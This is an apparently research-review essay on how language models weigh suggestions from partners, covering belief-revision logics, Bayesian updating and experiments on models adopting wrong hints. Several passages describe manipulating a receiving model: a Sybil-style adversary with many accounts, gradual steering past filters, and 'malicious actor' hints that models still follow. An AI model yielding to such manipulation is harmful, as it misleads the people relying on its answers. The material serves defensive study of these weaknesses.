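In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiments, suggesting a number that was off by one helped the models on some problems and harmed them on others. On problems the models could hardly ever solve, it raised accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 per cent, presumably because a number so close to the right answer still carries information about it. On problems the models usually solved, it lowered accuracy from 76 to 22 per cent in one comparison and from 100 to 41 per cent in another. Overconfidence cannot explain the drop from 100 per cent, because the models had been right every time on their own.

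Because of these reversals, no rule based on the source alone is optimal. Such a rule can only consult a partner on every question or on none. Suppose a receiver performs like the strong receiver on easy questions and like the weak one on hard questions, and gets equal numbers of each. With the 60 per cent partner, its accuracy is 63.5 per cent if it always consults, 57.5 per cent if it never does, and 66.5 per cent if it consults only on the hard questions.

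In the study's per-model estimates, the threshold rose from about zero or below on hard problems to at least 0.95 on easier ones for eight of the nine arithmetic models, and to 0.68 for the ninth.

A partner with any fixed reliability between 0 and 68 per cent would therefore help each of these models on some problems and harm it on others.

A simple rule can still lose little accuracy when the partner is good. With a source that is right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise off by one, every model did better by always consulting than by never consulting. Always consulting lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting selectively, while never consulting lowered it by 18 to 35. These figures assume an even spread of problems from hard to easy.

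The selective rule still uses the partner's reliability, but compares it with a threshold that depends on the receiver's own chance of solving the problem. The researchers estimated that chance by sampling many answers to each problem, which would take a lot of compute in ordinary use. A receiver that relied on its stated confidence instead would need that confidence to be calibrated.

### A rejected claim can still become the answer

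"Trust but verify" works only if a receiver that finds a mistake avoids it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. When the researchers suggested assignments that broke at least one condition, the twelve models adopted them in 93 to 100 per cent of trials.

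In separate trials, the models judged a sample of the same assignments and could write out their working. Eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90 per cent of the sample. Yet when asked to solve the puzzle, each model still adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the assignments it had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every faulty assignment when solving, even though it had rejected them all when judging.

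The comparison is uneven because the judges could work through the conditions, while the solvers had to answer immediately, with no working. When the judges also had to answer in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling valid assignments from faulty ones. Much of the gap may therefore arise because models that can check a claim had no room to do so while answering. The solvers also had to return a complete assignment and could not decline, so a model with no solution of its own lost little by copying a bad one.

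Other results suggest that these conditions are not the whole explanation. On a set of quantum mechanics problems, Qwen3-32B solved 99.5 per cent unaided and rejected 91 per cent of the wrong suggestions, yet adopted 99 per cent of those it had rejected. In the physics and biology tests that let models work before answering, ten of the twelve models typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 available tokens (word fragments). Gemma-4-31B was an exception. On electrical circuit problems, it adopted 93 per cent of wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once, but 21 per cent in the third of trials where it wrote the most working.

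Experiments on the models' internal activity also show that a model can detect a mistake without acting on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers could usually tell from this activity whether a suggested number had the correct last digit, but altering that signal barely changed the model's answer. In Gemma-4-E4B, altering the equivalent signal raised the share of suggestions the model adopted from 37 to 53 per cent.

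Asking a model for its verdict after it has answered doesn't solve the problem, because the verdict can follow the answer. On 60 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B called the suggested wrong number correct 58 times when asked before it answered. The researchers then replaced part of its internal state with the state from a run in which it had not adopted the suggestion. The model stopped adopting the suggestions and, when asked after it answered, called all 60 incorrect.

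Telling the model to verify suggestions is therefore not enough, and neither is showing in a test that it can. The model needs to check each suggestion before it answers, with room to write out its reasoning, and the result has to affect what it does next. A developer could enforce this with a separate program that removes any suggestion the model rejects.

That program would be only as good as the model's judgement. On the circuit problems, Llama-3.3-70B rejected 96 per cent of wrong suggestions but also 84 per cent of correct ones, and it could solve at most 14 per cent of the problems alone. If its partner were right on 80 of 100 such problems, copying every suggestion would give 80 correct answers. Removing every suggestion the model rejects would leave about 13 correct ones. Even if the model then solved 14 per cent of the remaining problems itself, it would finish with only about 25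 correct answers.

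## Trust as a test for admitting a claim in belief revision

A program that deletes every suggestion a model rejects either keeps or discards each claim. Logicians study such all-or-nothing decisions in belief revision, the theory of how an agent should change the set of sentences it accepts. In the basic theory, an agent accepts a sentence, accepts its negation, or accepts neither, without assigning probabilities.

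The standard version, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which contains every logical consequence of its members. No real agent works out all those consequences. The philosopher Isaac Levi answers this objection by saying that the set contains what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has noticed (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*).

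A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it. Levi's method of revision is to contract by the negation of the new sentence and then expand by the sentence itself.

Suppose a receiver believes that tin melts at 232 °C and lead at 327 °C, and a partner says that lead melts first. To accept this, the receiver has to give up at least one of the two figures, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and giving up the least useful first.

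### The success postulate

AGM revision has six basic postulates. With K for the old belief set and p for the new sentence, they are:

- Closure: the new set contains all its own logical consequences.
- Success: the new set contains p.
- Inclusion: the new set contains nothing beyond what follows from K and p together.
- Vacuity: if K does not contain the negation of p, the agent adds p and its consequences and removes nothing.
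- Consistency: the new set is consistent as long as p is.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences produce the same new set.

The Success postulate amounts to complete trust. A receiver that obeys it switches from tin to lead when any partner says lead, and switches back if the next partner says tin, so it always ends up with the last speaker's answer. In the Bayesian formula, this is a reliability of 1, which gives a claim infinite weight. A defender of AGM can reply that p stands for something the agent has already decided to accept, but then the theory leaves out that decision, which is where trust matters.

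### Filters on whole sentences

One repair is to screen claims before revising. In David Makinson's *Screened Revision* (1997), as summarised by PhilArchive, the agent first decides whether to revise at all by checking the claim against a set of core beliefs that are immune to revision. If the claim is consistent with them, the agent then revises in a way that keeps the core intact. Otherwise it leaves its beliefs unchanged.

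Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, generalise the filter. They start from any set C of credible sentences and any AGM revision:

new beliefs = K revised by p, if p is in C
new beliefs = K, if p is not in C

This rule satisfies relative success instead of success, meaning that the agent either accepts p or changes nothing. Further conditions on C are optional. A plausible one is that whatever follows from a credible sentence is also credible. Requiring any two credible sentences to be credible together would be unreasonable, since an agent may find both a claim and its negation credible.

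A filter on whole sentences handles mixed claims badly. Hansson and colleagues imagine an agent that finds it incredible that a dinosaur is alive in Australia, but has no view on whether a tree species from the dinosaurs' time survives there. A partner asserts both. Subexpansion, another AGM postulate, requires the agent to end up with at least the beliefs it would have if it revised by the dinosaur claim and then simply added the tree claim. The filter blocks the dinosaur claim, so the agent must keep its old beliefs and add the tree claim. But relative success doesn't allow it to accept only half of the report, so it must accept the dinosaur claim too. Hansson and colleagues avoid this by weakening subexpansion, which lets the agent reject the whole report, but it still can't accept the tree claim alone.

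### Trusting a partner to tell some states apart

In *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, Booth and Hunter (2018) describe a method that lets an agent accept only part of a report. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that he has a throat infection and that the jewel in his necklace is not a diamond. The patient has reason to believe the diagnosis but not the remark about the jewel, and the same would apply to a remark about his car.

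A patient may be ill or well, and a car's brakes may be worn or sound, which gives four possible states. The patient ranks these states by plausibility and divides them into groups. He trusts the doctor to identify the group that contains the true state, but not to distinguish between states within a group.

| State | Patient's ranking | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, brakes sound | Most plausible | Healthy |
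| Ill, brakes sound | Second | Ill |
| Healthy, brakes worn | Second | Healthy |
| Ill, brakes worn | Least plausible | Ill |

The doctor says, "You are ill and your brakes are worn." Only the last state, "ill, brakes worn", fits this report. The patient doesn't trust the doctor to distinguish it from "ill, brakes sound", so he widens the report to include both states. He then adopts the more plausible one and believes that he is ill and his brakes are sound. If the doctor had said only that the brakes were worn, the widened report would have included all four states, and the patient would have kept his original beliefs.

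If a partner's groups each contain a single state, the receiver trusts it completely and the method reduces to AGM revision. If all the states are in one group, the receiver ignores everything the partner says, including claims consistent with the receiver's beliefs, which AGM's vacuity postulate would require it to accept. Booth and Hunter see no reason to believe an untrusted source just because it doesn't contradict what the receiver already believes.

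A doctor can still affect the patient's beliefs about the car. Suppose she diagnoses carbon monoxide poisoning and adds that the car's exhaust is fine. If the patient thinks a leaking exhaust is the most likely cause of such poisoning, the most plausible state in the "poisoned" group includes a leak. He therefore accepts her diagnosis and concludes that the exhaust leaks, although she said it was fine.

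The groups represent what the receiver thinks a partner can tell apart, so they don't protect against a dishonest partner. Booth and Hunter illustrate this with a lamp that shines brightly with two good batteries, dimly with one and not at all with none. The receiver supplies one battery, which it believes is good, and an adversary supplies the other and tests the lamp in private. The receiver trusts the adversary to tell bright, dim and dark apart. If the adversary says "my battery works", the receiver does not accept the claim, because the adversary may have seen a dim light and assumed that its own battery was the good one. But the receiver would accept "both batteries work", because that is equivalent to reporting a bright light. An adversary that wants the receiver to believe its battery works therefore does better by claiming that both do.

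In this model the receiver either trusts a partner to make a distinction or does not. Hunter and Booth (2015), in *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision*, represent degrees of trust as distances between states, so that the most trusted report prevails. Booth and Hunter outline a procedure for two conflicting partners, in which the receiver merges states, starting with those closest together, until the reports no longer contradict each other. Suppose the distance between "ill" and "healthy" is 5 for the doctor and 2 for a neighbour. The neighbour's report that the patient is healthy loses its content first, so the doctor's diagnosis stands. Ten such neighbours would not outweigh the doctor, because their degrees of trust don't add up and the procedure would cancel all ten reports at the same point.

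### Liau's logic of belief, information and trust

Liau (2003) made trust part of the logical language. Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, restate the system. For one receiver and one partner, B(p) means that the receiver believes p, I(p) that the partner has informed it that p, and T(p) that it trusts the partner's judgement on p. The central axiom is

if B(I(p)) and T(p), then B(p)

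In words, a receiver that believes its partner has told it p, and trusts the partner on p, believes p. This also applies to the doctor's mixed report. A doctor who tells the patient that he is ill and that his brakes are worn has also told him that he is ill, so if the patient trusts the doctor on illness, he believes he is ill. But in this logic, trusting a partner on a combined claim does not imply trusting it on each part.

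The axiom implies that a receiver does not trust the partner on p if it knows it has been told p and still doesn't believe it. A receiver that hears "lead" and keeps tin therefore does not trust the partner on that point. The Bayesian account allows a middle position, where the receiver keeps tin but is less sure of it.

Liau's optional axioms extend trust further. Under symmetric trust, a receiver that trusts a partner on p also trusts it on the negation of p. Under transferability, a receiver that believes one agent trusts another on p also trusts the second agent on p. As written, transferability does not require the receiver to trust the first agent, so the receiver could trust the second agent solely because an untrusted agent does. A safer version would add that requirement.

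Dastani and colleagues point out that the logic describes the consequences of trust but hardly explains where trust comes from. They add topics and questions to the logic. An agent can then ask a financial website for an exchange rate the agent already knows and, if the answer is correct, trust the site on interest rates too.

### Discounting a claim towards ignorance

Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, published in 1976, allows partial trust without treating doubt about a source as evidence against its claim. The receiver divides one unit of support among sets of possible answers. Support for the set "ill or healthy" is uncommitted, because it favours neither answer. If a doctor says "ill" and the receiver trusts her to degree t, it assigns

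support for "ill" = t
support for "ill or healthy" = 1 − t

At t = 0.7, "ill" has support of 0.7, "healthy" has none, and the other 0.3 is uncommitted. At t = 0, all the support is uncommitted, and the report does not change the receiver's other evidence.

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic applies the same idea to partners that are unsure. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In the simplest form of discounting, the receiver multiplies the partner's belief and disbelief by its trust in the partner and assigns the rest to uncertainty. If the partner's opinion that the brakes are worn is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, a receiver with trust of 0.5 gets 0.4 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.55 uncertainty.

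Low trust under discounting means something different from low reliability in the Bayesian formula. On a two-option question, a partner's assertion counts against the claim if the partner's reliability is 10 per cent, but counts weakly in its favour under discounting with trust of 0.1. A developer who writes "trust: 10 out of 100" in a prompt could mean that the partner often knows nothing, which suits discounting, or that it is regularly wrong, which suits the Bayesian formula.

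*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) describes a middle option between accepting and rejecting a claim, without using numbers. An agent that hears a moderately credible claim stops believing the opposite but does not adopt the claim. This can change the agent's beliefs more than a discounted report would, because the agent gives up its existing view however good its reasons for it were.

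### Why weak reports add up only under weights

When a filter rejects a claim, the belief set does not change, so rejected claims cannot add up. Suppose a receiver is 80 per cent sure of B on a two-option question and accepts claims only from partners who are at least 75 per cent reliable. Several independent partners, each 60 per cent reliable, then say A. The filter rejects each report, whereas under Bayes' rule each one would multiply the odds of A by 1.5.

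| Reports for A | Confidence in B under weights | Answer under the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | B |
| 1 | 73% | B |
| 3 | 54% | B |
| 4 | 44% | B |
| 10 | 6% | B |

With weights, the receiver switches from B to A after the fourth report, whereas with the test it would keep B even after a thousand. The test can therefore make a receiver much less accurate. Eleven independent partners who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach a correct majority about 75 per cent of the time, so a receiver with no view of its own would do better to follow the majority than to reject every report and guess.

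The test also loses information above the threshold. If a partner with 76 per cent reliability claims A, the receiver's confidence in B should fall from 80 to 56 per cent. Under the test, the receiver accepts A outright, and if an equally reliable partner then says B, it accepts B outright. With weights, the two reports cancel out and the receiver returns to 80 per cent. Shafer's discounting works like weighting here. Under his rule for combining independent sources, two reports that each give a claim support of 0.4 together give it 0.64, and ten give it more than 0.99.

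The argument for thresholds starts from the fact that reports are often not independent. If one adversary sends all ten messages through ten accounts, the receiver should count them as one report and end up 73 per cent sure of B. If it treats them as independent, it ends up 94 per cent sure of A. The threshold test leaves it 80 per cent sure of B, much closer to the right figure. The adversary gains nothing by sending more messages, but it can still succeed by taking control of one partner above the threshold.

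Makinson's core beliefs give stronger protection against gradual steering. Every accepted claim has to be consistent with the core, and every revision keeps the core, so no sequence of messages can remove it. For the same reason, no amount of good evidence can correct a mistake in the core. Some other filters lack this protection. *A semantic approach to non-prioritized belief revision* describes one that rejects a claim if accepting it would change the agent's picture of the world too much. An adversary could get past this limit in small steps, unless the filter also compared each new picture with the original.

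Thresholds are also easier to inspect than weighted updates. A developer can read a list of which partners the receiver trusts on which topics, and find the rule that blocked a particular claim. To check a weighted update, the developer needs the receiver's prior, every partner's reliability and the assumptions about who copied whom. Software can record all of these, but someone still has to judge whether they were reasonable.

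A receiver that uses weights also needs a threshold, because it eventually has to give one answer. It can add up the evidence and apply a strict test to the total, for example by switching only when its confidence in the new answer exceeds 90 per cent. In the table, that would delay the switch from the fourth report to the ninth. An adversary with ten accounts would still succeed, so the receiver also has to identify which messages share a source and limit how much they can contribute in total.

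## What models do when told how far to trust a partner

Weights and thresholds both require a trust level for each partner, and the easiest way for a developer to supply one is to write it into the receiver's prompt. The prompt may state the partner's accuracy, give it a role such as professor, describe a shared past or warn against it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare this assigned trust with the trust models show in their answers. Models usually yield more when the stated trust is higher, but how much they yield can be far from what the prompt warrants.

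### An adviser with a stated accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a city. After a model answered, a second prompt described another language model trained on the same dataset and gave that model's accuracy, between 50 and 100 per cent, and its answer. The first model then gave a final answer. The researchers invented the second model, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked.

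The adviser's answer agreed with the receiver's, contradicted it, or was replaced with "xx". The second prompt either showed the receiver's own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Combined with six accuracy levels, this made 36 conditions. Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, answered 2,000 questions in each. The researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. These probabilities did not appear in the conversation, so when its first answer was hidden, the receiver had no record of that answer or its confidence in it.

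The models switched more often when their partner's stated accuracy was higher, whether or not they could see their own answer. The table gives averages over all accuracy levels. The last two columns give the observed change in confidence when the models could not see their own answer, divided by the change that Bayes' rule requires.

| Model | Switched after contradiction, own answer hidden | Switched after contradiction, own answer shown | Weight of opposing advice (Bayes = 1) | Weight of supporting advice (Bayes = 1) |
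|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | no access to probabilities | no access to probabilities |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the leading systems of 2026 may behave differently. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did about as well on the questions but did not follow the advice at all.

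Models change some of their answers simply because they have to answer again. GPT-4o changed 35.2 per cent of its answers when it could see neither its own earlier answer nor the adviser's. For Gemma 3 12B, the averages imply about 12 per cent.

The ratios in the last two columns are a rough measure because they divide by the change Bayes' rule requires. That change shrinks to zero as the adviser's accuracy approaches 50 per cent, which makes the ratios very large. A clearer measure is the confidence at which the receiver is equally likely to keep its answer or switch, which under Bayes' rule equals the adviser's accuracy.

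| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switching point under Bayes' rule | Switching point of Gemma 3 12B, own answer hidden | Switching point with a discounted prior and an extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 78% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% | 96% |

Gemma usually gave in to an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, unless Gemma was more than 77 per cent sure of its own answer, so its revealed trust in that adviser was 77 per cent. The prompt also gave Gemma a reason to yield less than the formula requires, because an adviser trained on the same data probably shares some of the receiver's mistakes, and its disagreement should count for less if it is also the less accurate of the two.

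Kumaran and colleagues describe the result as hypersensitivity to contradiction. Kawada and Kellis's update rule suggests a simpler account, shown in the last column. Suppose the receiver multiplies its earlier log-odds by 0.43, then adds the log-odds warranted by the adviser's stated accuracy, plus an extra 0.55, in favour of the option the adviser names. If the receiver is 80 per cent sure of B and an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70 per cent says A, its confidence in B falls to 31 per cent, where Bayes' rule gives 63. If the adviser says B, it rises to 88 per cent, where Bayes' rule gives 90.

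A single rule can therefore make a model overreact only to contradiction, because the discount on its prior and the extra push from the advice largely offset each other when the adviser agrees. This calculation uses three switching points from one model, so it only suggests a mechanism. The discount seems to come with the advice, because Gemma's confidence stayed almost perfectly calibrated when both answers were hidden.

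### The receiver's own answer in view

Gemma 3 12B switched answers less than half as often when it could see its own first answer. Seeing that answer also made the model overconfident by 21 percentage points on average when the adviser offered no answer, although the model had received no new information.

Simple copying does not explain this. In a task where the model had to pick the even one of two numbers, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent when it saw its real answer. The rate depended on whose answer the prompt said it was. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, the model changed it 33.2 per cent of the time, about as often as when it saw no answer (31.3 per cent).

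*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six more recent open-weight models. They were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it was reduced the overconfidence.

In a debate among agents, the developer decides how much of the earlier conversation each agent sees. Hiding an agent's previous answer reduces its bias toward keeping that answer, but that bias also offsets its overreaction to contradiction. When the previous answer was visible, the two errors nearly cancelled out in the Gemma models. After a contradiction, their final confidence was on average 9 points too high in the 12B model and less than 1 point too high in the 27B model. GPT-4o's was still 25 points too low. An average near zero can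 also hide large errors in both directions on individual questions.

Both effects also occur on questions that aren't about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, using Gemma's prior confidence, the advice and whether it could see its own answer. The same statistical model also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems.

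### When the stated accuracy hardly counts

Guo and colleagues found a much weaker response to stated accuracy, in much smaller models. They tested Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B on four-option exam questions. They added a sentence to each question saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thinks a particular option is correct. They sampled up to 500 answers per question and condition, each after written reasoning, to estimate how the answer probabilities changed.

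The dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the option it named by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. A Bayesian receiver would update by that much if the source were right 79 or 73 per cent of the time, respectively. The friend's opinion had almost the same effect. The professor's opinion raised the log-odds by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma, which corresponds to a reliability of 94 and 91 per cent.

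For a given source, the average shift was nearly the same whether the model had initially given the option a probability of 10 or 90 per cent. The equivalent of Kawada and Kellis's prior weight was close to 1, ranging from 0.92 to 1.09 across all nine combinations of model and source. These models reasoned before answering, whereas the Gemma model in Kumaran's study answered immediately. Reasoning may help a model keep its earlier view, although the questions and the models also differed.

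The size of the shift varied widely between questions, but much the same questions were vulnerable to every source. In Qwen, the shifts produced by the dog and the friend had a correlation of 0.86. A developer can therefore use hints from one source to find questions that are vulnerable to others. Among questions where the hint named a wrong option, Guo and colleagues selected the 20% that a friend's hint had shifted most. When they attributed the hint to a malicious actor, the wrong option gained 19 percentage points on these questions, compared with 6 on comparable questions chosen at random.

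In another test, on 200 questions per model, the hint came from an independent predictor with a declared accuracy. The models were told that the predictor spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so the formula for four options applies exactly. The named option stayed the same throughout, and only the declared accuracy changed. The last two columns show the reliability that would justify each average shift.

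| Declared accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma | Revealed trust, Qwen | Revealed trust, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | option ruled out | 2.00 | 1.72 | 71% | 65% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 | 81% | 60% |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 | 83% | 62% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 | 86% | 63% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 | 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 | 95% | 69% |
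| 100% | option certain | 4.41 | 2.10 | 96% | 73% |

Qwen trusts a predictor that is 95 per cent accurate the right amount, but it trusts a poor one far too much. Gemma treats every predictor as if it were right 60 to 73 per cent of the time, so it trusts bad ones too much and good ones too little. A developer who tested Qwen only with a highly accurate predictor would wrongly conclude that it follows the prompt well.

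The models can move away from an option when the professor in the prompt rejects it outright. When the professor thought the answer was *not* a particular option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models did not infer that an option must be wrong when a predictor that is never right has chosen it.

Noor and Yang's account of a receiver that doubts its prompt approximately fits these figures. Gemma behaves roughly as if it gave 10 per cent weight to the declared accuracy and 90 per cent to an assumption that the predictor is right 66 per cent of the time. For Qwen, the weight on the declared accuracy is about 16 per cent and the assumed accuracy is about 95 per cent. A model could reasonably doubt the prompt, but nothing in the prompt supports assuming that an unknown predictor is so accurate.

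### How training could produce a fixed response to hints

Guo and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from training with rewards. Suppose a developer gives a model a reward R whenever it picks the hinted option, and applies a penalty, with weight β, for departing from its original response to the same prompt. The model then does best by adding R/β to the log-odds of the hinted option, regardless of the source or question. Training on human ratings can have a similar effect if raters prefer answers that agree with them, even if the developer doesn't mean to reward hint-following.

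R/β compares the model before and after training, whereas the experiments compare one trained model with and without a hint. Three terms connect the two:

response to a hint after training = response before training + change that training makes to the hinted answer − change that training makes to the unhinted answer

The last term matters because training on hinted questions can also alter the answers to questions without hints.

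To test the idea, the researchers trained a small network on artificial four-option questions with two sources, one that carried no information and one that was right about 47.5 per cent of the time. The network first learned to shift its log-odds for a source's option by 0 if the source was useless and by 1 if it was useful. The researchers then rewarded it equally for following either source. Afterwards it moved substantially towards the useless source's option and even further towards the useful source's. This pattern resembles the one seen with the dog and the professor.

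The experiment shows that equal rewards can create trust in a useless source. It is weaker evidence about real language models, because the researchers chose to analyse a point in training where the network's response curves resembled those of real models. They had no access to the training records of the models they tested, and they do not claim to have found the cause of those models' behaviour.

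### The answer now and its resistance to later evidence

Telling a model how reliable a source is should affect both the model's current answer and how firmly it holds that answer when new evidence arrives. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects with a coin experiment. The prompt gives the probability of heads reported by a source and the accuracy of that source's past reports, which is either 95 or 55 per cent. The model estimates the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, then estimates again after seeing sixteen new tosses.

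Suppose the source reports a 75 per cent chance of heads. A Bayesian receiver that considers the report either right or worthless should start at 74 per cent heads if the source is reliable and 64 per cent if it is unreliable. If eight of the sixteen tosses then come up heads, its estimate should fall to 72 per cent for the reliable source and 57 per cent for the unreliable one. The receiver should give the less reliable report less weight at the start and also discount it sooner when the tosses don't match it.

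Li, Wu and colleagues report this comparison for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the table, 1.00 means that the first estimate moves one for one with the reported probability. The last column gives the share of that influence left after the new tosses.

| Model | Influence on the first estimate, 95% source and 55% source | Share left after sixteen tosses, 95% source and 55% source |
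|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no discount for the unreliable source | no faster loss for the unreliable source |
| Qwen3-8B | no discount for the unreliable source | 0.77 and 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | discount for the unreliable source | no faster loss for the unreliable source |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 and 0.82 | 0.83 and 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.88 and 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 and 0.74 | about 0.3 for both |

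Only Qwen3-32B clearly shows both effects, and its initial discount is still too small. A Bayesian receiver would have 0.95 and 0.55 in the first column. The reliability figure strongly affected how long the report influenced Qwen3-8B, but someone who looked only at first answers would think the model had ignored the figure.

The pattern also depends on the question. When the researchers asked for the probability that the next toss is heads, Qwen3-8B did discount the unreliable source at first, giving its report an influence of 0.60, against 1.11 for the reliable source. But after the sixteen tosses, only about a quarter of either report's influence remained. Both questions have the same correct answer for a Bayesian receiver, yet the model responded to them differently, so a developer cannot assume that a reliability statement tested with one question will work the same way with another.

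Telling a model what to believe has a different effect from telling it how far to trust a source. The researchers also instructed the models to assume a given probability of heads. No model revised that probability in response to the tosses when asked for the expected number of heads, but four of the six did when asked about the next toss. A developer who wants a partner's claim to remain open to correction should therefore present it as a report with a stated reliability rather than tell the receiver to assume it.

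### A described relationship in place of a figure

Buyl and colleagues assigned trust between two agents without saying how accurate either one was. Besides writing a relationship into the system prompt, they let the agents chat for three rounds or inserted a scripted friendly conversation. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself.

Two of their measures are behavioural. In an investment game, the receiver decides how much money to give its partner, who gets a multiple of that sum and may return some of it. In a persuasion test, the partner gives fixed arguments against the receiver's position, and the researchers record whether the receiver changes it.

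Every method of building trust made the models significantly easier to persuade, even though the arguments were the same. The models also readily invested with their partners, but mainly when the stakes were low and no distrust had developed.

Reported trust followed a different pattern. After friendly conversation, GPT-4o expressed much more faith in its partner, and Gemini rated its partner higher on both faith and predictability. DeepSeek's replies hardly changed. None of the models rated its partner as significantly more dependable. Across the experiments, questionnaire scores had either little correlation with behaviour or a strong negative one, so developers cannot use a model's replies about trust to predict how easily a partner will persuade it.

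The scoring may explain some of the weak correlation. Each score is the change from the model's answer with no relationship in place, so a model that already gives the most trusting answer cannot show an increase. The investment game is also an imperfect measure of trust, since people sometimes hand over money even when the other player cannot return any. A long and successful collaboration is some evidence that a partner is reliable, so being more easily persuaded by that partner is not always a mistake.

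A model's statements about itself can be misleading even when no partner is involved. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that the confidence a model states in words reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while the probabilities it assigns are more closely related to whether the answer is correct. Where developers can read those probabilities, changes in them are therefore the best measure of revealed trust.

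### Choosing between a number, a role and a warning

Guo and colleagues tested all three on the same two small models, so the effects can be compared on the log-odds scale. To test the warning, they put the hint in a passage that appeared to come from a website, then added a sentence telling the model that the passage was untrusted and not to rely on the suggested answer.

| Change to the prompt | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Gemma |
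|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy rises from 5 to 95% | +1.46 | +0.40 |
| Professor replaces dog | +1.46 | +1.34 |
| Malicious actor replaces dog | −1.96 | −1.64 |
| Warning added to a professor's hint | −1.96 | −1.54 |
| Warning added to a dog's hint | −1.02 | −1.55 |

Under Bayes' rule, the change in declared accuracy should have added 5.89. Replacing the dog with a professor had as much effect in Qwen and more than three times as much in Gemma. The question sets differed slightly between tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Gemma's.

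Both models still gave some weight to sources with the strongest negative descriptions. When a malicious actor "trying to mislead you" named an option, they moved towards it by about 0.44, as if the source were right 34 per cent of the time. After the warning, Qwen still treated the professor's hint as if it were 65 per cent reliable, and Gemma as if it were 72 per cent reliable. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction to follow.

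These results come from models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and stating the partner's accuracy as a number may work better in larger ones. In Gemma 3 12B, raising the stated accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent moved the switching point from 77 to 96 per cent. Evidence on roles is also mixed. Guo and colleagues cite Mammen and colleagues (2026), who found that expertise made models more likely to accept misleading endorsements, and Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that it had little effect.

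A sentence about trust usually moves the receiver in the intended direction, but the developer has to test the particular model to find out how far. A number is the best choice for such a test, because the developer can check it against the partner's record and compare the receiver's shift with the one Bayes' rule requires. A role such as "professor" can have a strong effect, but it does not specify a precise level of trust, such as 70 per cent. A warning is useful for reducing the influence of a message the receiver has to read, but if the message should have no influence, the developer should remove it.

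Adjusting a partner's stated accuracy can correct a model's bias only within limits. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B treated even an adviser described as 50 per cent accurate as 77 per cent reliable, and higher stated accuracies raised its trust further. No stated accuracy in the tested range would therefore produce the right level of trust in a partner that is correct 70 per cent of the time. If the receiving model's probabilities are available, a separate program can record them before the partner's message arrives and apply Bayes' rule using the partner's measured reliability.

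## Resisting manipulation without refusing correction

A measure of partners' reliability can be misleading when it averages over honest partners and ones trying to deceive. Suppose a receiver answers 75 per cent of questions correctly on its own. Four in five of its partners are honest and right 80 per cent of the time, while the rest always give a wrong answer. The receiver either adopts its partner's answer or keeps its own.

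| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always adopt the partner's answer | 64% |
| Never adopt it | 75% |
| Adopt it only from honest partners | 79% |
| Adopt it only from partners labelled honest, when 70% of labels are right | 73.3% |
| Pick the right answer whenever either agent has it | 91% |

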